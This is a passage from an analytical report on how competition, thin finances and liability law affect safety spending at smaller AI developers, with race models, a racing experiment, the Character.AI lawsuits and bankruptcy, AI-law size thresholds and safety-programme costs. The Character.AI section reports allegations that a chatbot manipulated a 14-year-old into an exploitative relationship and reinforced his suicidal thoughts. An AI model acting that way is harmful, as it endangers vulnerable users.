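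The comparison is also between races in which every firm has more money and races in which every firm has less, which differs from the position of a startup with $30 million competing against laboratories with billions. Such a startup might decide that it could not win the race however it divided its money between speed and safety, and spend the money on something else.

In the model, a firm can also slow its rivals down by convincingly committing to a slower, safer approach. A startup would struggle to make such a promise believable, because its investors decide every year or two whether to keep funding it and might replace a founder who kept the promise for too long.

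### Adding laboratories without making them poorer

When a fixed pool of money is split among more firms, each firm gains rivals and loses resources at the same time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separated these effects by letting each laboratory keep its own computing power when others join, so that any change in behaviour comes from the rivalry.

Each laboratory in Gan's model decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Working more slowly reduces the danger because safety research has longer to build up. But a catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the value of them all, so each has reason to count only part of the danger it creates. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least:

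N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value money loses for them if it arrives a month later. κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the whole industry's potential value. Gan used three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. The required reduction is about 8.3 per cent a month, nearly all of it due to the prize. Laboratories that had agreed on a common pace would need a reduction of only 0.25 per cent to accept the delay.

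Adding laboratories raises the requirement, and they go faster:

| Laboratories | Hazard reduction needed per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The race here runs from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The 75 per cent figure is an assumption Gan took from a published scenario, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size. The changes also depend on the table's assumption that, at a given pace, the industry's total hazard is the same however many laboratories there are. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, laboratories may slow down as more join, although the total risk still rose in every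 case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five.

In Gan's model, every laboratory spends a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power on safety. Laboratories can rush, but they can't cut safety work to do so, which is the choice that matters most to concerns about smaller developers. When Gan raised the share to 25 per cent, the laboratories raced faster and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 53.6 per cent. The laboratories also don't take customers' payments into account, though these are a pressing concern for a startup with seven months of cash.

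The laboratories are also level with one another, but Gan's formula for the prize can show what happens when one is behind. Against two equal rivals, a laboratory that is level with them raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points for each month it saves. That gain drops to 1.1 points if it is a year behind and 0.5 if it is two years behind, so a laboratory has less reason to hurry the further behind it falls.

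#### Open publication

Gan also found that if every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, they would slow to the pace they would set under a common agreement. No laboratory could get ahead, so none could win customers from the others by hurrying. Each would also have reason to consider all the danger its findings added, because those findings would move every laboratory forward together.

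Smaller developers that publish their weights do much less than this. They release the weights after training, which gives them a head start, and the weights needn't reveal how they trained the model. Gan says real releases fall short of the ideal because of delays, private research and foreign rivals' ability to read what a laboratory publishes. A startup's openness also doesn't stop the leading laboratories from keeping their own findings secret.

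### When a rival is a reason to wait

Competition can lead a company to delay a release as well as rush it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing an AI product immediately and testing it first. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market, which can push both firms into releasing too early. But if the two products are likely to have the same faults, each firm can learn a lot by letting the other release first. When testing isn't very informative, the firms may hold back more than is best for their joint profits.

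Whether rival firms rush to release or wait for each other depends partly on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. If the risk is low, they may rush. If it is higher, they wait for each other, and if it is higher still, neither would release immediately even if they were cooperating. A rush is also more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, because a product that proves safe for one firm is then probably safe for both, and being early is worth more.

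Many smaller developers adapt the same few open-weight models, so their products may well share faults. A startup in second place could watch for problems in the leader's product and fix them in its own. But that requires waiting, and a company close to running out of cash might have to release first. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe, but a developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights.

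In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time. When the danger is high enough, the firms can settle into a pattern where the leader pauses if it gets too far ahead of safety research, while the laggard always races. The danger in the model depends only on the most capable AI in existence, so the laggard adds none until it takes the lead, and its racing is not necessarily reckless. Development also costs nothing in the model, so the laggard can race indefinitely.

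They also found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues, however, had found that ignorance makes a race safer. The findings probably differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety only once. Such a team can use information to judge how close the race is, but not to respond to a rival that speeds up.

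### An experiment with paired players

People may not behave as they do in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move took them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a Safe rival it paid 2.4 units rather than the 1 for playing Safe, and against an Unsafe rival it paid 2 rather than 0.6. A game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2.

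The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had played Unsafe in six out of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of a setback.

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and 64 per cent of the time in a 10 per cent group that the researchers added later.

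They then looked for other patterns. Such exploratory analysis is weaker evidence, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find something. The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002 in the fullest version of the analysis). For a player in an average position whose own last move was Safe, this multiplies the odds of an Unsafe move by about 1.8, raising a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent.

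The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. When both players had just played Safe, those further ahead were less likely to play Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move (p = 0.048 with the control, p = 0.113 without it). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again.

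In a regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had also registered in advance, the effects of the rival's last move (p = 0.057) and of position (p = 0.064) both narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold. Even their fullest analysis explains little of the variation in players' moves. They also warn that each move depends on the whole history of the game, so none of these figures shows that one move caused the next.

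Any tendency to play Unsafe when behind may have a simpler explanation than fear of falling behind. Under the rules, only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could take the higher payment for Unsafe in every remaining round at no risk. A real developer that is losing still faces that risk, because its model can cause an incident that ruins it.

The experiment also left out harm to other people, which is the main concern with a dangerous AI model. Players risked only their own winnings, and they might have been more or less careful if strangers could have been harmed. Because every player had a rival, the results can't show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without one.

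### Being behind and being poor

The players all started level and could not run out of money, and a player who fell behind could make the same moves as the leader. So even if falling behind did make players less careful, that wouldn't show that being short of money makes a company less careful.

Falling behind rivals and running short of money are separate problems, and a company can easily have only one of them. Discovery Loop is behind but rich, while OpenAI is near the front but has struggled to raise money. The two problems also call for different remedies. Another year's funding should slow down a company that is rushing because its cash is running out, but a company that is rushing because a rival is ahead might spend the same money on going faster.

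A company that is both far behind and poor might give up or take bigger risks. Fudenberg and Koh cite older research on races in which firms that fall behind become discouraged, and Gan's formula for the prize leads to the same conclusion. But Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments in which people competing for a prize often took bigger risks when they were unlikely to win.

These findings may be compatible, because trying to catch up costs more than skipping a safety test. A company that wants to catch up by training a larger model needs a great deal of computing power, which a company short of cash can't pay for. Skipping a test costs nothing and saves a few weeks. A company could therefore stop trying to match the leaders and still skip the test, if a few weeks could affect its survival.

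Safety shortcuts are more likely to make a difference when a startup is racing companies of its own size. A startup that has no hope of catching OpenAI may be level with three others that are all asking the same investors for money. If one releases early and shows those investors a growing number of users, the others have reason to do the same. The race models and the experiment apply best to smaller developers in this situation, because the competitors are close together and can see one another's releases. A short runway also adds most to the pressure here. However, the prize is only another year or two of funding, so the models' conclusions about firms racing towards a catastrophe they all expect don't carry over.

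Many startups avoid the race for the most capable model. Character.AI stopped developing its own models and adapted other companies' instead. A developer that makes software for hospitals or law firms competes on how well it knows their work, and its customers may care more about reliability than about who was first. A startup that leaves the main race has much less reason to match the leaders' speed, but it still needs a product people will pay for before its cash runs out.

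## Who pays for the harm when a developer has little money

Companies normally have a financial reason to prevent accidents, since courts can make them pay for the harm they cause. That reason is weaker for a company that couldn't pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes people and firms as "judgment-proof" when they cannot fully pay the damages they legally owe. They tend to take too little care because others bear part of the loss from an accident.

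Suppose an AI model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 million of harm, and a $1 million precaution would halve that chance.

- Average harm prevented: 0.5% × $500 million = $2.5 million
- Average liability avoided by a developer with $20 million: 0.5% × $20 million = $0.1 million

The precaution is a bargain for society as a whole. But the developer would be spending $1 million to save $100,000, so if liability is its only concern, it skips the precaution. A developer with assets of A breaks even when:

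0.005 × A = $1 million, which gives A = $200 million

This formula doesn't include the size of the harm, because other people bear whatever exceeds the developer's assets. The threshold would still be $200 million if the harm were $500 billion. Halving the chance of a harm that large would be worth $2.5 billion to society, but a company with $100 billion would spend at most $500 million to do it. Even the richest laboratories are judgment-proof against a large enough catastrophe, and smaller developers are judgment-proof against much smaller ones.

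The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the $1 million precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the whole 1 per cent chance of losing everything. The precaution is then worthwhile for any developer with at least $100 million. The developer with $20 million would avoid only $200,000 in expected losses and would still skip it.

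The developer would not choose to buy liability insurance either. A fair premium to cover the full $500 million in harm would be $5 million, or $2.5 million if it took the precaution, while going uninsured costs the owners only $200,000 on average. Shavell also found that judgment-proof parties have too little reason to buy liability insurance.

"Assets" here should include everything the owners would lose, which can be far more than the company's cash. Investors valued Arcee AI at more than $1 billion in September 2026, so its owners have enough at stake to want the precaution, provided that an accident would destroy the company. A high valuation can make owners careful, but it doesn't ensure that victims are compensated, because most of it would disappear once the lawsuits began. A startup that has just failed to raise money lacks both the valuation and the cash.

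Lenders can protect themselves against owners' gambles by charging more interest or refusing the loan, but strangers harmed by an AI model can't.

### When a poor company takes more care

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that when precautions cost money, a company at risk of bankruptcy may take too little care or too much, and a richer company is not necessarily more careful than a poorer one. If an accident bankrupts a company, whatever it has left goes to its victims and other creditors. The owners would then have lost the money they spent on safety even if they hadn't spent it, so safety costs them less than its price.

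For example, a company with $8 million has a 60 per cent chance of causing a $9 million accident. Spending $1 million would cut the chance to 50 per cent. This prevents only $0.9 million of harm on average, so the precaution costs more than it is worth. The owners want it all the same:

- Without the precaution: 40% × $8 million = $3.2 million left on average
- With the precaution: 50% × $7 million = $3.5 million left on average

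Beard's effect depends on the accident being likely, because the safety money is "free" only if an accident happens. In the earlier example, the developer with $20 million keeps $19.8 million on average if it skips the precaution and $18.9 million if it takes it. Counting Beard's effect lowers the break-even point only from $200 million to $199 million.

A high chance of going bankrupt for some other reason doesn't change the owners' choice about whether to take the precaution. If the company has a 50% chance of running out of money whatever it does, the owners' average payoff halves with or without the precaution. Beard's objection is correct, but it gives little reassurance about rare disasters. It would matter more for a company whose product is likely to bring lawsuits, such as a chatbot that millions of teenagers use.

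### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on conversational AI at Google, which declined to release their chatbot. Kruppa and Schechner reported in *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* (2023) that executives had told Shazeer and De Freitas at least once that the chatbot fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Shazeer later said that big companies wouldn't launch anything fun because they saw too much risk to their brands.

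They opened their service to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026) reports that users could create chatbot characters and role-play with them, and that the founders said openly that users should decide what the service was for. The mobile app followed in May 2023 and had about 1.7 million downloads in its first week. Many users were children and teenagers, some of whom formed close emotional attachments to the characters.

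In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts her allegation that a manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. More families sued over harm to their children. Kentucky's attorney general also sued, alleging that the company had failed to get parents' consent for children under 13 and had used what minors shared to improve its model.

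The company settled the families' cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount, so no court decided whether it was responsible for the deaths and injuries they alleged. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October 2026, the same month Character.AI filed for bankruptcy.

The timing suggests that a lack of money didn't make Character.AI careless. Its founders had wanted to release a chatbot since their time at Google, where money was no obstacle, and the company raised $150 million within months of opening to the public. It banned open-ended chats for minors later, when it was losing money. Liability changed its behaviour, but only after children had allegedly come to harm.

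#### The Google deal

In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire both founders. Dupré calls the payment a lifeline, but much of it went to buy out the company's shareholders. The payment was about 45 times the $59.4 million that Character.AI had in the bank when it went bankrupt.

Nothing public suggests that anyone arranged the deal to escape lawsuits. But it shows why a startup's value may not guarantee good behaviour. Founders and investors may sell their shares before victims come forward, and the remaining company may have little money to pay the claims. US law lets creditors recover some payments that a company made while insolvent or to cheat them, but a solvent company can generally pay its shareholders.

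The families also sued Google, a richer defendant, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed Garcia's claims against it to proceed, including one that Google had supplied a component of a defective product. Google joined the settlement, but how the companies divided the cost is not public.

#### The bankruptcy

Character.ai's chief executive blamed lawsuits, regulators and "operational headwinds" for the company's troubles, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Koebler reported that the company said in its filings that its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems.

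Character.AI had more than $50 million in debts, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It held an auction in early December. Disney won a non-exclusive, permanent licence to some of its technology for $20 million, and a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the chatbot service. The new company's bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court still had to approve both sales at a hearing set for December 7 and 8.

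The cash from both sales plus what the company had in October comes to about $104 million, or somewhat less if Disney paid part of its share in advance. If the company kept losing $8.5 million a month until the planned closing at the end of December, about $60 million to $80 million would remain, before lawyers' fees. The known debts, close to $50 million, could be paid in full. A bankrupt company is therefore not always judgment-proof, although further claims could quickly use up what is left.

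Character.AI's companion chatbot, which was well below the frontier by the end, allegedly harmed its users one at a time. Families therefore had time to sue, regulators to object and the company to change. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, the claims could all arrive at once and be thousands of times larger than the developer's assets, with no earlier lawsuits to prompt more care.

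### Where victims stand in the queue

US bankruptcy law sets the order in which creditors are paid. Lenders with collateral, such as the company's equipment, come first, up to the value of that collateral. The costs of the bankruptcy itself, including legal fees, come next, followed by certain protected debts, such as some unpaid wages and taxes. People the company has injured usually rank below all of these, alongside unpaid suppliers. Shareholders are last and often get nothing.

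Any part of the Character.AI settlements still unpaid in October would normally be an ordinary unsecured debt of this kind. The families would share the money with many others. Bot Mutiny found more than 200 names on the company's list of creditors and other interested parties.

Suppose a failed developer has $30 million left. It owes $10 million to a lender with collateral, $5 million in bankruptcy costs, $15 million to a cloud-computing supplier and $85 million to victims. After paying the lender and the bankruptcy costs, it has $15 million left for the $100 million it owes the supplier and the victims. They each get 15 cents per dollar owed, so the victims receive $12.75 million.

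A law could put victims ahead of lenders and suppliers in the order of payment. In this example, victims would get $25 million, or 29 cents per dollar. Lenders would also have a reason to check a developer's safety before lending, because its accidents could cost them their money. But the developer would still be $60 million short, because changing the order of payment doesn't add to its assets.

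Liability insurance can help victims, since they can often collect from a policy that covers their injuries without sharing the proceeds with the company's lenders. The payout is limited to the cover the company bought before it failed.

### What happens to the models and the chats

A trained model is often among a failed developer's most valuable assets, and the law encourages the company to sell it. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI sought to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as the law allows. Buyers pay more for a model if they don't have to worry about lawsuits over its past, which leaves more money for creditors. But such a sale also means that the model can keep running under an owner who doesn't have to pay for the harm it has already done.

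Smirks and Pangs was incorporated on November 13, one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company tried to keep its backer secret until the judge required it to disclose the name. The backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. It is unclear how much money Smirks and Pangs will have after the purchase. If its owners put in little beyond the purchase price, Character.AI, which has run out of money, will have sold its models to another company that could struggle to pay for future harm.

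The new owner is buying the brand, the website and apps, the models, and 58 contracts for servers and other AI infrastructure. Most of the staff have already gone to Disney. Character.AI (2026) said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the buyer would maintain its safety and privacy standards. The seller and the buyer have promised this, but the auction mainly tested who would pay the most.

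User data caused a longer dispute. The states counted more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, and 42 attorneys general opposed the sale on the terms offered. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that in November the deal depended on a court order allowing chats to move without users' further consent, and that the deal's privacy promises were due to end at closing.

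The states and the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. On October 30, the judge declined to require one but encouraged the company to consider it, according to the anoni.net community's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Trustee appointed one in November. By the time of the auction, Character.AI had said that the buyer would not receive accounts belonging to users under 18 or any data linked to those accounts.

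A model can retain personal information after the accounts and chats it learned from are removed, so Jones argues that the court should delay the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models. The states asked the court to exclude from the sale any models trained on certain sensitive data. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. One was a 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data it had collected from children under 13.

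Those orders show that regulators can demand a model's destruction, but they were based on how a company obtained its data. The states could not make that argument about a model that has dangerous abilities but was trained on lawfully obtained data. The developer's creditors would lose money if the court blocked the model's sale, and the highest bidder might want it for those abilities. If the developer had already published the weights, destroying its own copy would not stop others from using the model.

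### Lighter rules for smaller developers

Ordinary liability law has no general exemption for small AI companies, but the newest AI safety laws place most of their duties on large ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

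All frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. Only the large ones must publish and follow a safety framework, and the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to them. A developer below the computing threshold has none of these duties, whatever its revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets its threshold at $500 million in revenue. Developers above that figure must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028, but again only of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

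The European Union's AI Act relies more on computing power than on revenue to decide which developers face stricter rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, however small the company is. The Act allows small companies simpler ways to comply. For most violations, it limits their fines to the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while larger companies face the higher. The separate rules on fines for general-purpose models don't include this limit for small companies, though they require fines to be proportionate.

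Arcee AI's largest Trinity model is a useful test of these thresholds. It uses about 13 billion parameters to process each token and trained on 17 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 13 per cent of the European threshold and 1.3 per cent of California's. Companies that only adapt models usually have even fewer duties. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

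#### Should they have lighter duties?

Supporters of lighter duties can argue that fixed costs burden small developers more. If a framework and an annual audit cost $2 million, Anthropic could pay for them with about 16 minutes of revenue, while a developer with $30 million in the bank would spend a fifteenth of its cash. Strict rules might then protect the leading laboratories from competition without making anyone safer, since most smaller developers' models are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

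A small company can build a dangerous model, and the judgment-proof problem suggests that small companies need rules more than large ones do. A company with $50 billion at stake has a strong reason to prevent a $500 million accident, while one with $20 million has much less reason because it can't lose more than it has. Laws that exempt small companies therefore rely on liability to deter the companies it affects least.

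Revenue is an especially poor measure of danger. Discovery Loop and Safe Superintelligence each raised at least $1 billion without a product to sell. Either could train a model above California's computing threshold without having to publish a framework. The revenue rule exempts rich laboratories without customers as well as the poor startups it was presumably meant to help.

Computing power is a better measure because it has some connection to what a model can do. It becomes less reliable as developers get more from the same computing power or use distillation to copy abilities from a stronger model. A fairer rule would start with a cheap test of every reasonably capable model and require expensive work only from developers whose models show dangerous abilities.

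### Making sure somebody can pay

One way to deal with judgment-proof companies is to require every developer to hold a minimum amount of money or carry insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that both can improve companies' decisions about risk, but can also keep out companies with few assets whose work is worth doing.

The effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can observe the developer's precautions. In the first example, full cover costs $5 million without the precaution and $2.5 million with it. If the insurer can check, the developer takes the precaution, because spending $1 million on it saves $2.5 million in premiums. If the insurer can't check, it charges the same either way, so the developer gains nothing from the precaution and loses even the original $100,000 incentive to take it. Shavell reached the same general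 conclusion, that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they can't.

AI insurers would need access to test results and the skill to understand them. They also have little history to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from. An insurer that overestimated it would charge premiums that put harmless companies out of business, and one that underestimated it would sell cover it couldn't honour. Even with accurate pricing, the developer with $20 million would spend $3.5 million on its premium and precautions, more than a sixth of its money.

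The US nuclear industry shows how companies can share a risk that is too large for one insurer. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident exceeds that coverage, all operators contribute to a common fund. A similar fund for AI would give the leading laboratories a reason to watch smaller developers, since they would share the cost of those developers' disasters. It might also make smaller developers less careful unless their contributions depended on how safely they worked.

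#### Punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a different way to address harms too large to compensate. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the developer took. The developer would pay these damages in cases where it still exists and has money.

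In the first example, the developer has only $20 million, so $480 million of the possible harm would go unpaid. At a 1 per cent chance, that is an average of $4.8 million. If the same fault also has a 50 per cent chance of causing a $1 million warning accident, punitive damages of $9.6 million after that accident would add the missing amount to the developer's expected payments, because 50% × $9.6 million = $4.8 million. A precaution that halved both chances would then save the developer about $2.7 million on average, so it would be worth taking.

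If the warning accident has only a 5 per cent chance, the required punitive damages rise to $96 million, which the developer can't pay. The precaution, which halves both chances, would then save the developer at most about $0.6 million, so it would skip the precaution again. Weil's method works on a small company only when warning accidents are much more common than catastrophes and share the same cause. He also supports compulsory insurance, which would help when the damages exceed a company's assets.

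American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Weil's approach would therefore often require changes to the law. In a liquidation, punitive damages generally rank below ordinary unsecured claims, so the threat is weakest for a company about to fail.

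#### Investors and suppliers

Legislators could instead make a developer's investors or suppliers liable for what it can't pay. An investor liable for the unpaid $480 million would have an expected loss of $4.8 million, which the $1 million precaution would cut to $2.4 million. The investor would therefore insist on the precaution, and could use a board seat to do so.

Many investors would probably refuse to fund the company, since that risk is almost as large as the $5 million stake in the earlier venture-fund example. Others might invest through companies with few assets. After a 1990 US law increased liability for oil spills, shippers and cargo owners quickly looked for ways to limit their exposure. A rule for AI investors would have to deal with the same response. It would also punish small shareholders who had no control over safety unless it applied only to those with real influence.

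Suppliers vary even more in what they can do. A cloud company knows how much computing power a customer uses, but it may not know what the customer is training. Google's position in the Character.AI cases was unusual because it had employed the founders, licensed the technology and supplied computing power. A developer that publishes its model's weights for free has almost no control over the thousands of companies that adapt them, so making it pay for all their accidents might stop it from publishing. That would be a serious loss unless the model was dangerous, in which case it could be desirable.

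#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people and place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also let the government block dangerous models, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

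The liability rule would do little by itself about a developer with $20 million, for the reasons Shavell gave in 1986. It might also not cover a person who deliberately uses a model to make a weapon, depending on how courts interpreted "unintended actions". Inspection and the power to block a release are better suited to companies with little money because they don't depend on a developer's ability to pay for harm afterwards. They would apply to such companies only if the final law covered dangerous models from small developers. An evaluator would also still need time to test each model, and the company would be using up its cash in the meantime.

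## Small safety teams and short testing periods

Some safety work costs a company of 30 people almost as much as it costs a company of 3,000. To test whether a model could help somebody grow a dangerous virus, a developer of any size needs a virology expert, some computing power and several weeks. Other work, such as watching for misuse, grows with the number of users. Because of the fixed costs, a small company that runs the same safety programme as a big one spends a much larger share of its money on safety.

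### What a safety programme costs

Developers seldom publish what they spend on safety, so estimates have to rely on scattered evidence. The most specialised safety work is testing for dangerous abilities. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, has five authors and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a comparable assessment from Shanghai AI Laboratory, has 21. Author lists are a poor substitute for headcounts because they can leave out contractors and don't show how long anyone worked, but five people is probably near the minimum for an assessment that broad.

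Cybersecurity tests can also need expensive materials. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a test in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had made public. To build the test responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

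The computing bill depends mostly on how long the test tasks are. Running 1,000 tasks ten times each, with 2 million tokens per run at $2 per million, would cost a developer $40,000. If the model works for hours on each task and uses 100 million tokens per run, the same number of runs would cost $2 million.

Adversarial testing means trying to trick a model into doing what its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI used more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023. That left about seven months for testing and for further training to fix what the testers found.

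Incidents can happen at any hour. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Small companies usually have their engineers take turns being on call instead.

The table below estimates the cost of a modest programme. The headcounts are invented. Each employee costs $350,000 a year, roughly what Character.AI paid. The first line also includes ten unpublished software flaws at $75,000 each. The remaining costs, for computing and outside help, are guesses.

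| Work | Staff | Yearly cost | Does the cost grow with the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | 3 | $1.8m | Very little |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | $1.0m | Very little |
| Security | 2 | $1.0m | Somewhat |
| Incident response | 1 | $0.5m | Somewhat |
| Safety training | 2 | $1.0m | Yes, with the size and number of models |
| Monitoring | 1 | $0.7m | Yes, with the number of users |
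| Total | 11 | $6.0m | |

This programme would take 20 per cent of a $30 million yearly budget and 0.2 per cent of a $3 billion one, although the larger company would need to spend more because it has more users and bigger models. If its spending on safety training and monitoring were a hundred times higher, in line with its budget, those two items would cost $170 million and the whole programme about $174 million, or 5.8 per cent of its budget. The smaller company would still spend more than three times as large a share.

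Security costs could narrow the gap further. A leading laboratory's model weights are worth more to thieves than a smaller company's, so protecting them properly may cost far more than the table's estimate.

If the smaller company has $30 million and no income, and would otherwise spend $2.5 million a month, a programme that costs $500,000 a month cuts its runway from twelve months to ten. Safety salaries matter more here than they did at Character.AI because this company spends far less on everything else. Dropping the programme would gain the company two months, but it would still have to raise its next round of funding.

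Most AI startups don't need all this. Those that build their own models usually do so for a narrow market, according to *Startups and AI policy* by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups. One of its examples is UnaliWear, whose wristband detects when its wearer falls.

A developer of general-purpose models can also put off expensive tests until the results of a cheaper one indicate a need for them. In 2024 Magic, a small company building AI programmers, promised to introduce a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored more than 50 per cent on a public programming benchmark. This is a sensible way to save money if the benchmark is a good indicator of the danger. Programming skill is a reasonable warning sign for cyberattacks but a much weaker one for biological risks.

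### How many people do the work

Few public figures exist on safety staff at smaller developers. Character.AI had six in late 2026, an unusually clear count, but the company had already lost most of its employees. Total headcounts at least set an upper limit. Eleven safety staff would have been more than a third of Arcee AI when it had 30 employees, and about a quarter of Discovery Loop's 43.

A company can write a safety policy with very few staff, and the published policy doesn't show how many people carry it out. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists Magic and the Canadian developer Cohere alongside Google DeepMind and Microsoft in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

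Job titles can also understate how much safety work a developer does. At a company of 30 with no safety team, the engineer who trains the model may also test it. This arrangement is weak because the person who decides whether the model is safe has spent months trying to finish it.

### What startups told researchers

The main interview and survey studies of AI startups come from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. They mostly cover privacy, bias and scientific standards, and barely address models that might help with weapons. They still show how people at small companies think about work that brings in no money.

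In *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) found that practitioners outside the largest technology companies faced many of the same ethical problems as those inside them, but with less money, no in-house researchers to consult and a greater risk that their organisation would fail. Hopkins and Booth also found that limited resources created or worsened several conflicts, including one between managing those resources and getting the best performance from a model.

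For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Amy Winecoff and Elizabeth Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at early-stage AI startups. Many founders cared about scientific rigour, but the outsiders they depended on often could not judge it or were more interested in the business. Founders therefore exaggerated in their marketing while trying to keep their own standards inside the company. If investors can't tell careful testing from careless testing, paying for careful testing doesn't help a founder raise money. These were founders' own accounts, though, and people rarely tell an interviewer that they don't care about rigour.

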